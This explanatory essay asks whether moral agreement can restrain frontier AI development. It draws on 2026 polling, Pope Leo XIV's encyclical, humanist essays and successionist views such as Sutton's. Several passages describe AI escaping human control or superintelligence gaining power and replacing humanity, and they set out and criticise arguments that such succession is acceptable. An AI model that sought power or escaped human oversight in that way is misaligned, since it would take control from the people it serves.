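# Can moral agreement restrain the development of powerful AI?

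## The question and its terms

Since the early 2020s, a small number of companies have built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hold conversations, write software and do parts of scientific research, and now replace each system with a stronger one within months. Many people want to slow, steer or stop this work, but they disagree about what could do so, including whether moral agreement could. If most people came to regard some kinds of AI as wrong to build, would their agreement restrain the companies and governments that want to build them?

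Most people who voted in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 thought that AI does more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but AI companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released a new flagship model on 9 November, Google on 10 November and OpenAI on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 12 new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year.

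This does not make public opinion powerless. The companies had almost certainly planned those releases before the vote, and the Congress that the voters elected does not sit until January 2027. But a majority can clearly think badly of a technology while its makers keep developing it. This may be because the opinion is too recent to have had any effect, or because it matters too little to people when they vote. It may also be because people are worried about bills or safety, and a conviction about right and wrong would have had more effect.

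### Four terms

Moral consensus means wide agreement that something is right or wrong. Nearly everyone holds that a shopkeeper who shortchanges a blind customer does wrong, even if the sum is a penny and the customer never notices. Agreement that something is risky or costly differs because it doesn't require a moral judgment. For example, nearly everyone agrees that black ice is dangerous, but they don't think it is morally wrong.

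Cultural groundwork means gradually changing what people take for granted, through essays, sermons, films, teaching and public argument, before anyone proposes a law. A child who learns at school to be ashamed of littering may grow into a voter who finds a fine for it unremarkable. The councillor who proposes the fine, rather than the teacher, then gets the credit. Because the effect takes so long to appear, it is hard to establish. A historian can show that the sermons came before the statute, but has more trouble showing that the statute would have failed without them.

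Ideological momentum is the push a technology gets from beliefs that it is good, destined or necessary to win a race. Suppose a school board buys a tablet for every pupil because it believes the future is digital and the next district already has them. The board considers whether pupils read better with tablets only afterwards, if at all. The firm selling the tablets wants money, but the board makes none from them, so momentum deserves a name separate from profit. In the case of AI, President Donald Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A far smaller group goes further and believes in successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable, desirable or inevitable.

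Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. Someone can strongly oppose changing the clocks twice a year but never choose a candidate because of it. AI had some salience in November 2026, when over half of voters called AI data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models, a major factor. But when asked for their single most important issue, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy, according to exit poll results published by CBS News (2026).

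### Wrong, dangerous, or expensive for me

The same person can say in one conversation that AI is wrong, that it is dangerous, and that it is expensive for them. These objections lead to different politics because resolving each one takes different concessions.

People may object to AI for practical reasons, such as a higher electricity bill, a lost job, or a data center nearby. Money can often settle these objections. The company can pay for its own power supply, the town can collect tax from the data center, or the builder can choose another town. The White House took this approach in a legislative framework of March 2026, which called on Congress, among other things, to prevent electricity costs from surging. Such a law could satisfy many opponents of data centers without slowing any AI company's research.

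The claim that AI is dangerous concerns serious harm, from cyberattacks to systems that escape human control. The natural remedies for such harm are technical and administrative. According to AP, proposals circulating in Congress in December 2026 included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the strongest models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that a company could use to stop its own system. A person whose only objection to AI is danger should, in principle, drop that objection once there is good enough evidence of safety.

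Payment or proof of safety does not answer the objection of someone who thinks AI is morally wrong. A daughter who is appalled by a chatbot that imitates her dead father will not feel better on learning that it is cheap and has passed its tests. Some people object in the same way to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task). In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi described a debate in late 2026 over what people should do if they ever had a superintelligence that reliably did what its makers intended. Many participants, including Zvi, did not want to give the future over to AI even then.

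The categories overlap. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that the pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". This is a claim about danger, but it becomes a moral claim once one adds that the companies are risking other people's lives without their consent. Much of the campaigning against AI depends on that step from saying that AI might kill people to saying that nobody has the right to impose that risk on others.

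Opinion polls seldom separate the three complaints. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 63% of registered voters surveyed in April 2026 thought AI hurts privacy and 56% thought it hurts job creation. US competitiveness with other countries was the only item on which more people saw help than harm, by 38% to 32%. These answers are about effects. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI has been developing "too fast", which could express any of the three complaints. The same is true of the exit poll finding that AI does more harm than good. Such majorities may contain a lot of moral consensus or hardly any, and the difference matters once bargaining starts. If a company offers cheaper power, the people who objected to the cost leave the campaign, and only those with other objections stay.

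### Four levels of constraint

A campaign can win praise, a promise, a regulation or a prohibition, and writers who say that moral pressure "worked" often don't say which they mean. The following scale distinguishes these outcomes.

1. A public statement, which obliges nobody to do anything. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

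2. A voluntary commitment, which the company that makes it can also withdraw. Company safety policies belong here, and so does the accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026. Anthropic has also promised six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Such access remains at the company's discretion, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. After METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI speeds up the company's work, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their public report.

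3. A binding rule on how a thing is done. A law that requires audits is the standard example: the developer may build what it likes, as fast as it likes, provided that it lets the auditors in. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting a federal bill in November 2026 to add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build new ones, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. New York already has an AI safety law, and its attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it from January 2027, as the Japanese newsletter in FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports.

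4. A binding limit on whether, where or how fast a thing is done. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would be a limit of this kind for the whole country. Smaller ones exist already. In November 2026 voters passed local measures to restrict data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Some were outright bans or moratoriums. Others only require an approval or deal with zoning, and these sit nearer to level 3 until an official refuses a permit.

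Every later case, from the slave trade to nuclear power, has a place on this scale based on the rule that took effect, regardless of what the campaigners had asked for.

The scale ranks constraints by kind, not by how much effect they have. A county moratorium on data centers is at level 4, but it may only move a building elsewhere. On this point, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, mentions Google's $15 billion data center expansion in Malaysia. Conversely, a rule about how to do something can cost so much to follow that people stop doing it, even though no law forbids it.

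A high level does not prove a moral cause either. One bill before Congress in November 2026 would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. That is a level 4 limit, but its purpose is to hold back a rival, which fits well with the belief that AI is a race to win. To count a constraint as the result of moral agreement, one needs separate evidence of why people imposed it.

### Who builds frontier AI, and how fast it is moving

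Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies building or competing to build these models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and Alibaba in China. Most of them depend on one chip supplier, Nvidia, so a government that controls chip sales has some control over who can build the models. The companies can limit themselves. US states can pass laws, and Lau and colleagues think they may move faster than Congress. Congress could set a national rule, but its members have not agreed on whether federal law should override stricter state laws. Other national governments can regulate what companies build or sell on their territory. Only a treaty could bind both the United States and China, and no treaty yet limits how capable a model may become.

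A common measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced it at METR in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. By November 2026 the horizon had reached about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in the technology news site The Information. That is a nearly fiftyfold rise in under two years, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks along the way. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to *MIT Technology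 Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Figures from daily work are lower. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such company data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He may well be right about the current level of capability, but OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and cultural groundwork usually takes years or decades.

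### Three views and where they part

Some writers, churches and campaigners hold that caution about AI will win politically only after people agree on what they value and what being human means. Others hold that belief in AI progress, and the competition behind it, will override any such agreement. A third group holds that limits on AI come from coalitions whose members agree on the limit without agreeing on values.

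Parts of these views are compatible. For instance, shared values might be necessary for restraint but not enough to overcome competition. But the views still differ on four points, and there is evidence on each.

One question is how much moral agreement about AI already exists. If there is little, people who want to settle values first have a lot of work to do, and the releases of November 2026 are no evidence of what a real consensus would do. If there is a lot, the same releases are a problem for their position, because developers keep releasing models despite the agreement.

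Widespread agreement may not lead to law. When an issue has low salience for the majority, meaning they care less about it than about other issues, they can lose for years to a minority that has money and cares about little else. People who put values first expect moral conviction to raise salience, because people vote on what they think is morally wrong. Coalition builders doubt that they need to wait for this, and would rather bring together parents, unions and neighbors of data centers, who each have a separate grievance.

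All sides also appeal to history. In December 2026, the advocacy group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The lessons of an earlier campaign depend largely on whether people's values changed before the law did or followed it.

The hardest disagreement concerns competition. Suppose two companies both believe they ought to stop developing powerful AI, but each expects the other to continue. A company that stopped alone would lose its customers and staff, and the technology would arrive anyway, so both continue despite agreeing that it is wrong. Their agreement could change what they do if it produced a statute that bound both companies, or a norm, meaning a shared expectation about proper conduct that people enforce on one another with or without a law. Two countries have no common legislature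 to pass such a statute, and each government has to judge whether the other is keeping its word.

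## The case for settling shared values first

Before a legislature can bind two competing companies, someone has to tell it what the law should protect. Writers who want to settle values first think nobody has yet done this convincingly for AI. They include a pope, a secular philosopher, an advice columnist and an essayist who admires the Amish. They disagree about many things, including God, but together they make a case that has four steps.

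A society that wants to refuse a technology needs to say what the technology would damage. A town that values its quiet can turn down an airport and explain why. If the town is only vaguely uneasy, it will have no answer when the developer asks for evidence of harm.

If nobody else describes a good life alongside AI, the people who already have a vision of the future set the direction. *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, Brian Boyd's 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, quotes Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, as writing in 2017 that a merger of humans and machines was "probably our best-case scenario". A senator who dreads that prospect but has no alternative to offer can only argue for less of Altman's future or for delaying it.

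A shared account also lets people find out that others object. Boyd's example is parents who keep smartphones from their children. A child's complaint that everyone else has one is much easier to resist when the child's friends don't. Without a shared account, each parent who objects has to hold out alone, even if half the parents in the class feel the same way.

The last step is that people whose objections are grounded in this way keep them even when offered benefits. In vitro fertilization gives this claim some support. Many people thought it was wrong in the early 1970s but stopped objecting once they knew healthy children born from it. The Catholic Church, which had a worked-out account of why it was wrong, still objects, although fertility clinics now operate legally in most of the world.

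The first step, that no restraint can start without shared values, is too strong. The Ohio voters who restricted data centers, in local measures that the Cato Institute counted, did not first have to agree on what a human being is. Boyd or the Pope could answer that those measures restrict buildings, and that cheaper power would win many of the voters back. That is a fair answer, but it supports only the weaker claim that restraint needs shared values to last.

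### A humanism with no blueprint

Sigal Samuel called for a new humanism in her Vox essay *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Humanism here means the view that human beings and their flourishing are a proper basis for value and choice. The essay opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, saying he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Few people would openly reject that aim, apart from the successionists Samuel is answering. It is harder to define flourishing in a way that doesn't support the successionists' case.

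Samuel therefore drops three ideas from older humanism: that humanity has a purpose in the universe, that human beings can be made perfect, and that humans rank above other species. A humanist might now want to drop them because each gives a reason to favor AI over humans. If humans exist to bring intelligence into the universe, a machine that does so better has a claim to take over. If people matter because they can approach perfection, replacing them with something closer to perfect looks like success. And if humans outrank cows because they are cleverer, a cleverer AI outranks humans.

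She replaces them with plurality, the idea that there are many good ways to live and no single best one. A technology deserves support if it widens the range of lives open to people. A translation tool that lets a deaf teenager follow a lecture widens that range, while a hiring system that rejects everyone with an unusual career narrows it. Samuel also wants people to judge technology from the human point of view, without claiming to speak for the cosmos, and to proceed by small steps. People can reverse small steps, which matters if nobody knows in advance which lives will turn out to be good.

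In Samuel's Vox interview *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, explains why such an account is missing. She argues that digital technology has left people lonelier, busier and more uncertain, and so less able to trust one another. Some then treat their low opinion of humanity as enlightenment, but Vallor thinks it is a symptom of the breakdown of institutions and local networks of care. One reader had written to Samuel, "I'm disgusted to be a human." Samuel thinks the same distaste attracts people to transhumanism, a movement that aims to use technology to evolve the species into something better.

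Vallor agrees with critics that humanists were wrong to deny that other living things can have feelings, intelligence or moral standing. She also denies that there is a blueprint for what a human should be. She borrows the word "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, and told Vox that humans may be the only creatures who have to decide each morning whether to keep their commitments or live differently. She thinks people crave a positive vision. Her claim that loneliness causes contempt for humanity is a philosopher's diagnosis, and it would take survey evidence to establish it. But if she is right, essays about humanism will do little by themselves. The cultural groundwork would have to include youth clubs and care for the old, to give people some reason to think well of each other.

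Judging from the human point of view invites the charge of speciesism, the complaint that favoring one's own species is a prejudice like racism. The English philosopher Bernard Williams answered it in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. Williams agreed that the universe does not care about human beings but denied that people need it to. In his view, people care about humans as humans, and they can care about anything, including animals, only from a human standpoint. He also thought the comparison with racism fails. "She's a human being" explains why a passer-by pulls a stranger out of a river, but "he's white" explains nothing, so a racist pressed for reasons usually adds a further claim, such as a false one about intelligence.

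Williams then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after considering everything fairly, that the world would be better without humans. He thought the right question to ask a human who agreed with them was whose side they were on. A critic can reply that nationalists ask the same question of anyone who opposes a war. Even if Williams can answer that objection, he has shown only that humans may take their own side, and a general who wants the strongest AI before China gets it also believes he is on the human side.

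### What Pope Leo asks for

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, often for readers outside the Church as well. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the industrial revolution, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He almost certainly chose the date deliberately, because days after his election in 2025 he had told the cardinals that he took his name partly in honor of Leo XIII, and he described AI as part of another industrial revolution.

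In Catholic teaching, every person has dignity because God made human beings in his own image. People don't earn this dignity by being clever or useful, so they can't lose it to a machine that is more so. Leo applies this idea to mistakes in the encyclical. In a passage quoted in Big Technology's *The Pope Takes On AI*, he writes that an algorithm's error is a flaw to correct, but a person's error can profoundly change that person. He also denies that AI can offer the connection, love and care that humans can. On this view, someone who compares a person with a model by test scores has misunderstood what a person is.

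Leo's list of harms covers war, disinformation, surveillance, addictive algorithms and the decay of democracy. He likens AI to a weapon of war and wants the world to disarm it. He asks governments for robust regulation and a slowdown. Developers who took the list seriously would have to give up some profitable products, since addictive apps make money for their owners. In his first interview as pope, Leo had already warned of "extremely rich people" who invest in AI and ignore the value of human beings, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo XIV warns artificial intelligence must never replace human thinking, creativity*.

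Pope Leo has used the word "pause" in more than one sense. Before the encyclical, he said that "we must pause and reflect" on the freedom and inner life of children. That is a request to think, which a company could grant without delaying anything. In the encyclical he goes further, calling for a slowdown and arguing that a pause need not be opposed to progress. Wysocki (2026) points out in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that he had raised the subject long before it filled the news in September 2026.

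Late that month, on a flight home from France, reporters asked Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks. He said that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that political leaders, AI leaders and social organizations should sit down and talk about the problem, The Korea Times reported in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He also said he was not in panic mode and slept at night. These are public statements, level 1 on the scale, although the regulation he wants would be level 3 and an enforced slowdown would be level 4.

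On that flight Leo appealed to the warnings of AI experts. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, had done the same a few days earlier, as Christian reported in *Experts* (2026). Green said that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgment about slowing down. This is an argument about danger, and an atheist could make it too. The Church has a long account of human dignity, but both men relied on AI experts on the question of how fast to develop AI.

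They had an unreceptive audience in Washington. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in", and has called fears of AI going rogue a hoax. *The Pope Takes On AI* predicted in May that Leo would probably fail to slow the technology, as others had, though such letters get AI companies' attention. A few months is too short a time to judge an encyclical, but companies released new models in November 2026, which fits the prediction.

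### Choosing the life before the tool

Boyd takes a more local approach. The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015), after the Amish, for a culture's choices about which technologies to adopt. In Stephenson's telling, all cultures make such choices, but the Amish make them knowingly. They ask whether a device fits their *Ordnung*, or rule of life. Amish communities have considered roller skates, compressed air and power tools in this way and reached different answers.

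Boyd thinks Americans work backward, letting a technology develop without direction and only afterward developing an "ethics of" it, as they did with teenagers' use of smartphones. He wants people to choose first the ends they want AI to serve, then the kinds of AI that serve those ends, and to reject the rest. Before making either choice, they have to know who "we" are. Monks and traders will want different things from AI, and Boyd sees no point in asking what humanity as a whole wants from it.

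The Amish can carry this out because a congregation shares a faith, meets in person and can discipline its members. They also decide only what they themselves will use, and their refusal of cars has not slowed car production. Deciding only for oneself is enough for many uses of AI. A school, for example, can keep chatbots out of its classrooms whatever other schools do. It does not help with superintelligence, because a community that declines to use such a system still has to live in a world where it exists.

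A restraint on development therefore needs a larger "we", and researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute have tried to construct one with OpenAI funding. Their method, which Boyd describes with some admiration, uses a chatbot to interview people about how ChatGPT should answer hard questions, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot keeps asking for reasons until it reaches something the person treats as basic, which it records as a "value card", such as "Religious Adherence". Other participants then vote on which of two cards is wiser in a given situation. The result is a "moral graph" of values and the contexts in which each takes priority.

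In a trial with 500 people, 89% agreed that their own value was stated and placed fairly in the graph, even where others had not voted it the wisest. That figure is impressive for such contentious questions, but it measures whether people thought the process had treated them fairly, and someone can think so while still believing that the winning value is wrong. Boyd himself worries about power. Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he argues that whoever frames the alternatives has already made much of the choice, and here that would be OpenAI.

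In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026), John Nelson thinks that a national "we" already exists. He draws on the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's idea of "public values", the near-unanimous beliefs of a political community about what citizens are entitled to, what they owe to society, the state and one another, and which principles government should follow. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, more than nine in ten backed religious freedom, free speech, equality between the sexes, equal civil rights, bodily liberty and physical safety. More than eight in ten backed privacy, economic opportunity, health care for those who need it and protection for minorities.

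Nelson would rather rely on these values than on ordinary polling because opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind them change slowly. He wants citizens to meet, learn about AI and work out what their values imply for it. This partly meets the demand for a shared account, since a campaign would not have to create one from nothing. But Bozeman's respondents agreed on words that can support opposite policies. As Nelson says, everyone favors fairness, yet people still fight over affirmative action. A voter who puts physical safety first might want to halt frontier AI, while one who puts health care first might want it sooner because it could lead to new drugs.

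### A brain implant under both accounts

Leo and Samuel disagree fundamentally about human nature. For a Catholic such as Leo, God gives human nature and people may not redesign it. Samuel and Vallor think that humans have always remade themselves. If people must settle what being human means before they can make rules, this disagreement should produce different rules, most clearly for a device that changes the body. Neither account proposes a law on brain implants, so what follows works out what each seems to imply about them.

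Suppose a paralyzed man wants an implant that lets him move a cursor by thinking. In its 2008 instruction *Dignitas Personae*, the Vatican's doctrinal office accepted gene therapy on body cells in principle and rejected genetic engineering for purposes other than medical treatment. By the same reasoning, the implant is a form of healing. On Samuel's account, it makes possible lives that the man could not otherwise lead. A regulator who followed either view would demand safety trials and then approve the implant.

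Suppose a law firm expects its young lawyers to have implants that improve their memory. A Catholic can object that the firm treats workers as equipment to upgrade. Samuel's test also counts against the firm, because people who want to practice law with an ordinary brain lose the chance. Both accounts support a rule that forbids employers from requiring implants.

The two differ over a healthy woman who wants a better memory and is under no pressure to get one. The operation is wrong under the 2008 reasoning, however well it works, and a legislator who shared that view might permanently ban the sale of such implants. Samuel's commitments favor a small trial with implants that surgeons can remove. But the gap may narrow. If a million people bought the implant and employers came to expect it, private choices like hers would have the same effect as the law firm's policy, and Samuel's test would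 then justify a limit as well.

The disagreement about human nature changes the rule in one of the three cases, where the choice is between a permanent ban and a permission that the government can withdraw. It seems to change nothing for frontier AI at present, since neither Leo nor Samuel wants AI to replace people and both favor going more slowly.

That result is awkward for anyone who says people must first agree on what being human means. They can instead make the weaker claim that people need to share only the conviction that humans matter and that nobody may replace them. This claim is more plausible, but it is close to the view that people can agree on a limit while keeping their own reasons for it, and it requires much less agreement beforehand.

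### How a shared account would reach a legislature

Samuel's commitments would help a legislator judge a bill on AI, but they do not explain how the bill gets to a vote, or why a party leader would spend time on it when voters care more about the economy. Boyd concedes that some of the most fundamental decisions about AI may be impossible in the present state of American politics, and he looks to states and local communities instead. He would like to ban lethal autonomous weapons entirely. As an achievable step, he suggests that the major powers let AI target tanks and planes but never people, because they should see that this benefits all of them. Governments could accept that proposal out of self-interest, without sharing any idea of the good life.

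Nelson comes closest to describing how moral agreement could lead to restraint. He traces the US agencies for medicines, the environment and road safety to widespread dismay at quack remedies, foul air and traffic deaths. But he also says that governments adopted such tools only after severe harm. Americans presumably valued their children's lives before quack remedies killed any of them, so the deaths led to regulation that those values alone had not produced. His recent example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, in which Congress prohibited the spread of explicit images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Victims of those images could describe what had happened to them. Superintelligence has no victims yet, and if the warnings about it are right, restrictions adopted only after it harms people would come too late.

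Another problem is that a country may not be able to settle its values before it legislates. Nelson holds that public values take shape through politics, as people bargain, try out laws and revise them. If he is right, legislating is part of how a country settles its values. He therefore advises the states to start experimenting now.

Shared values can also speed up a technology's development. The list that Nelson and Bozeman use to assess new technologies includes national security and widely shared prosperity, and supporters of the AI race appeal to both. At a 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance recalled holding a French saber and praised the civilization that France and America had built with such weapons. A listener could agree with everything he said about civilization and conclude that America should build AI faster. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting Empty Humanism in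 AI Policy* argues that AI companies now routinely combine similar rhetoric with appeals to rivalry with China when they lobby against regulation.

The best precedent for settling values first may be *Rerum Novarum* (1891), the letter whose anniversary Leo chose. It taught that employers owe workers a wage they can live on. John Ryan, an American priest, developed the idea in his 1906 book *A Living Wage*, then helped draft Minnesota's 1913 minimum wage law, which covered women and minors. One can trace the path from the moral teaching to a binding rule, but it took 22 years and had the help of workers who wanted higher wages regardless of the Pope's views.

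## The case that ideology and competition override moral objection

People who doubt that moral agreement can restrain AI think its builders all have competitors whom no local law can reach. A Minnesota employer who wanted to pay women a living wage was in a similar position in 1913. The state law that John Ryan helped to draft that year stopped rivals in Minnesota from undercutting him by paying women less, but rivals in Iowa, which had no such law, still could. Many doubters also think AI's builders don't want restraint, because the builders believe AI is good or destined.

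People often conflate the claim that AI is driven by the beliefs of engineers, investors and officials, who are working toward a future they want, with the claim that incentives drive it whatever anyone believes. Changing people's minds could slow development if beliefs are the cause. It would do little if incentives are, because an engineer who has a change of heart and resigns can be replaced.

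### Beliefs that welcome the outcome

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He is also the most eminent defender of successionism. In 2025 he gave the Dwarkesh Podcast an argument with four premises:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
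2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI, or to humans who have augmented themselves with it.

Sutton's first premise, that humanity has no common view on how to run the world, is true today, and his third depends on it. Researchers will go past human level only if nobody stops them, and Sutton expects nobody to, for lack of a common view. But to stop them, the few governments whose territory could host this research would need to agree only about the research, not about how to run the world.

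The fourth premise is also open to doubt. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide where to drop it. Sutton could answer that the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the gap between either and a superintelligence, and that chimpanzees have no say in whether humans cut down their forests. That is a good answer, but it makes his conclusion sound more like a warning than a reason to celebrate.

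Sutton nevertheless encourages people to think positively about succession. He sees designed minds as the latest great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and thinks people can choose to regard them as offspring and take pride in them. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power. People who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would not calmly give them control just because Nazis are human too. Sutton replied that humanity's record is far from perfect, so he is open to change. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he went further and proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI. However, he also told Patel that change should be voluntary. If he means that, he should take seriously the objection of the 64% of Americans who told pollsters that AI is developing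 too fast.

Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. A particular AI might fail this standard. A superintelligence that felt nothing would be a poor successor, and Faggella has called for international coordination to prevent anyone from building the wrong one. A successionist can therefore favor developing AI slowly, though few voters would share that reason.

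Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI built as fast as possible. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", based it on thermodynamics. He claims that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, roughly disorder, and that the movement should help this process along. But a likely outcome isn't necessarily a good one. Wildfires turn free energy into entropy very quickly, and people still have good reason to put them out. If Verdon answers that physics fixes the direction and people affect only the speed, his argument still allows people to choose to go slower.

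In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an early statement of views that later had supporters in the White House. He presented technology as the source of growth and named "tech ethics" and "sustainability" among the ideas he considered enemies. He insisted that humans will always be the masters of technology, so he is not a successionist like Sutton, who expects humans to lose control of it and wants them to accept the loss. Their reasons for wanting AI built are incompatible, so refuting one man's argument would not refute the other's.

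### Kulveit's account of why such ideas spread

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, has an explanation that does not depend on whether any of these ideas is true. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who build AI know the argument that humans would probably lose control of much more powerful minds, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds other tensions: the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and a well-founded habit of expecting progress to improve life.

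People repeat ideas that relieve this discomfort because such ideas are pleasant to believe. They also alter these ideas and combine them with older ones, and the versions that relieve the most discomfort spread furthest. Kulveit expects the successful versions to let AI developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism can support all three beliefs. It can present AI as humanity's child, which makes the engineer a proud parent and makes human extinction seem more like retirement.

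But Kulveit calls successionism one of the less common results. Developers more often tell themselves that the risk is small or that "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). These justifications are a bigger problem for people who want to settle values first, because a developer who uses them may already agree with Pope Leo that humans matter and that nobody should replace them, and build AGI anyway.

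Kulveit supports his account with quotations, which show that the ideas exist but not why people hold them. He also makes a testable prediction that the tension is greatest for people closest to AGI, in time and in their social circle. If he is right, successionism should be more common on teams that build frontier models than among similar engineers elsewhere. But that difference could arise only because people who like the idea apply for those jobs. Interviewing the same people before and after they join would help to rule this out.

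A sharper test would compare developers who think AI is very dangerous with developers who think it is safe. Only the first group has much discomfort to relieve, so Kulveit's mechanism predicts more successionists in that group. Researchers could also randomly assign some AI engineers to read about the risk before rating an essay in favor of succession. If the warning made the essay no more attractive, that would count against his mechanism. The age of the idea is weak evidence either way. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, before today's pressures existed, but Kulveit expects people to reuse old ideas.

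A reader of Kulveit's post objected that someone could write nearly the same analysis of AI safety, which also gives its members a heroic part in the story of the century. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about ideas of AI doom. The objection limits how people can use his account in an argument, because a flattering belief can still be true. For example, vaccines work even though a doctor may believe in them partly because vaccination flatters doctors.

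### How many developers hold these views

Much of the evidence about developers' beliefs is anecdotal. In 2025, for example, Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco on the worthy successor, and people from the AI industry attended. People who attend an event on that topic are not a representative sample of AI developers.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about something close to successionism. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. So the tension that Kulveit describes is probably real for many researchers. But the questionnaire gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so successionists had no way to disagree. To count successionists,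 a survey would have to ask developers at the frontier companies, anonymously, whether they expect AI to replace humanity and, separately, whether they would mind. Without such figures, the label can be applied only to individuals who have argued for the view.

Some critics attribute a single ideology to the whole industry. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose beliefs they see as driving the pursuit of AGI. Ozy Brennan objected in Asterisk magazine in 2024 that the label lumps together people who disagree with one another.

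Brennan's view is more convincing, at least on recent policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tight controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Nvidia calls such controls "misguided". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Some people in these movements want to halt work on superintelligence and others want to speed it up. Even if the movements share an origin, as Gebru and Torres could reply, that origin cannot explain what either group does.

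### Competition without belief

The historian Thomas Hughes used the phrase "technological momentum" for the inertia of large systems. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he studied electric power as a system that included banks and factories as well as machines. People who have invested money and careers in such a system have reasons to keep it growing. The system can also be hard to reverse. For example, a city that has spread out to suit cars is hard to turn back into one that suits pedestrians.

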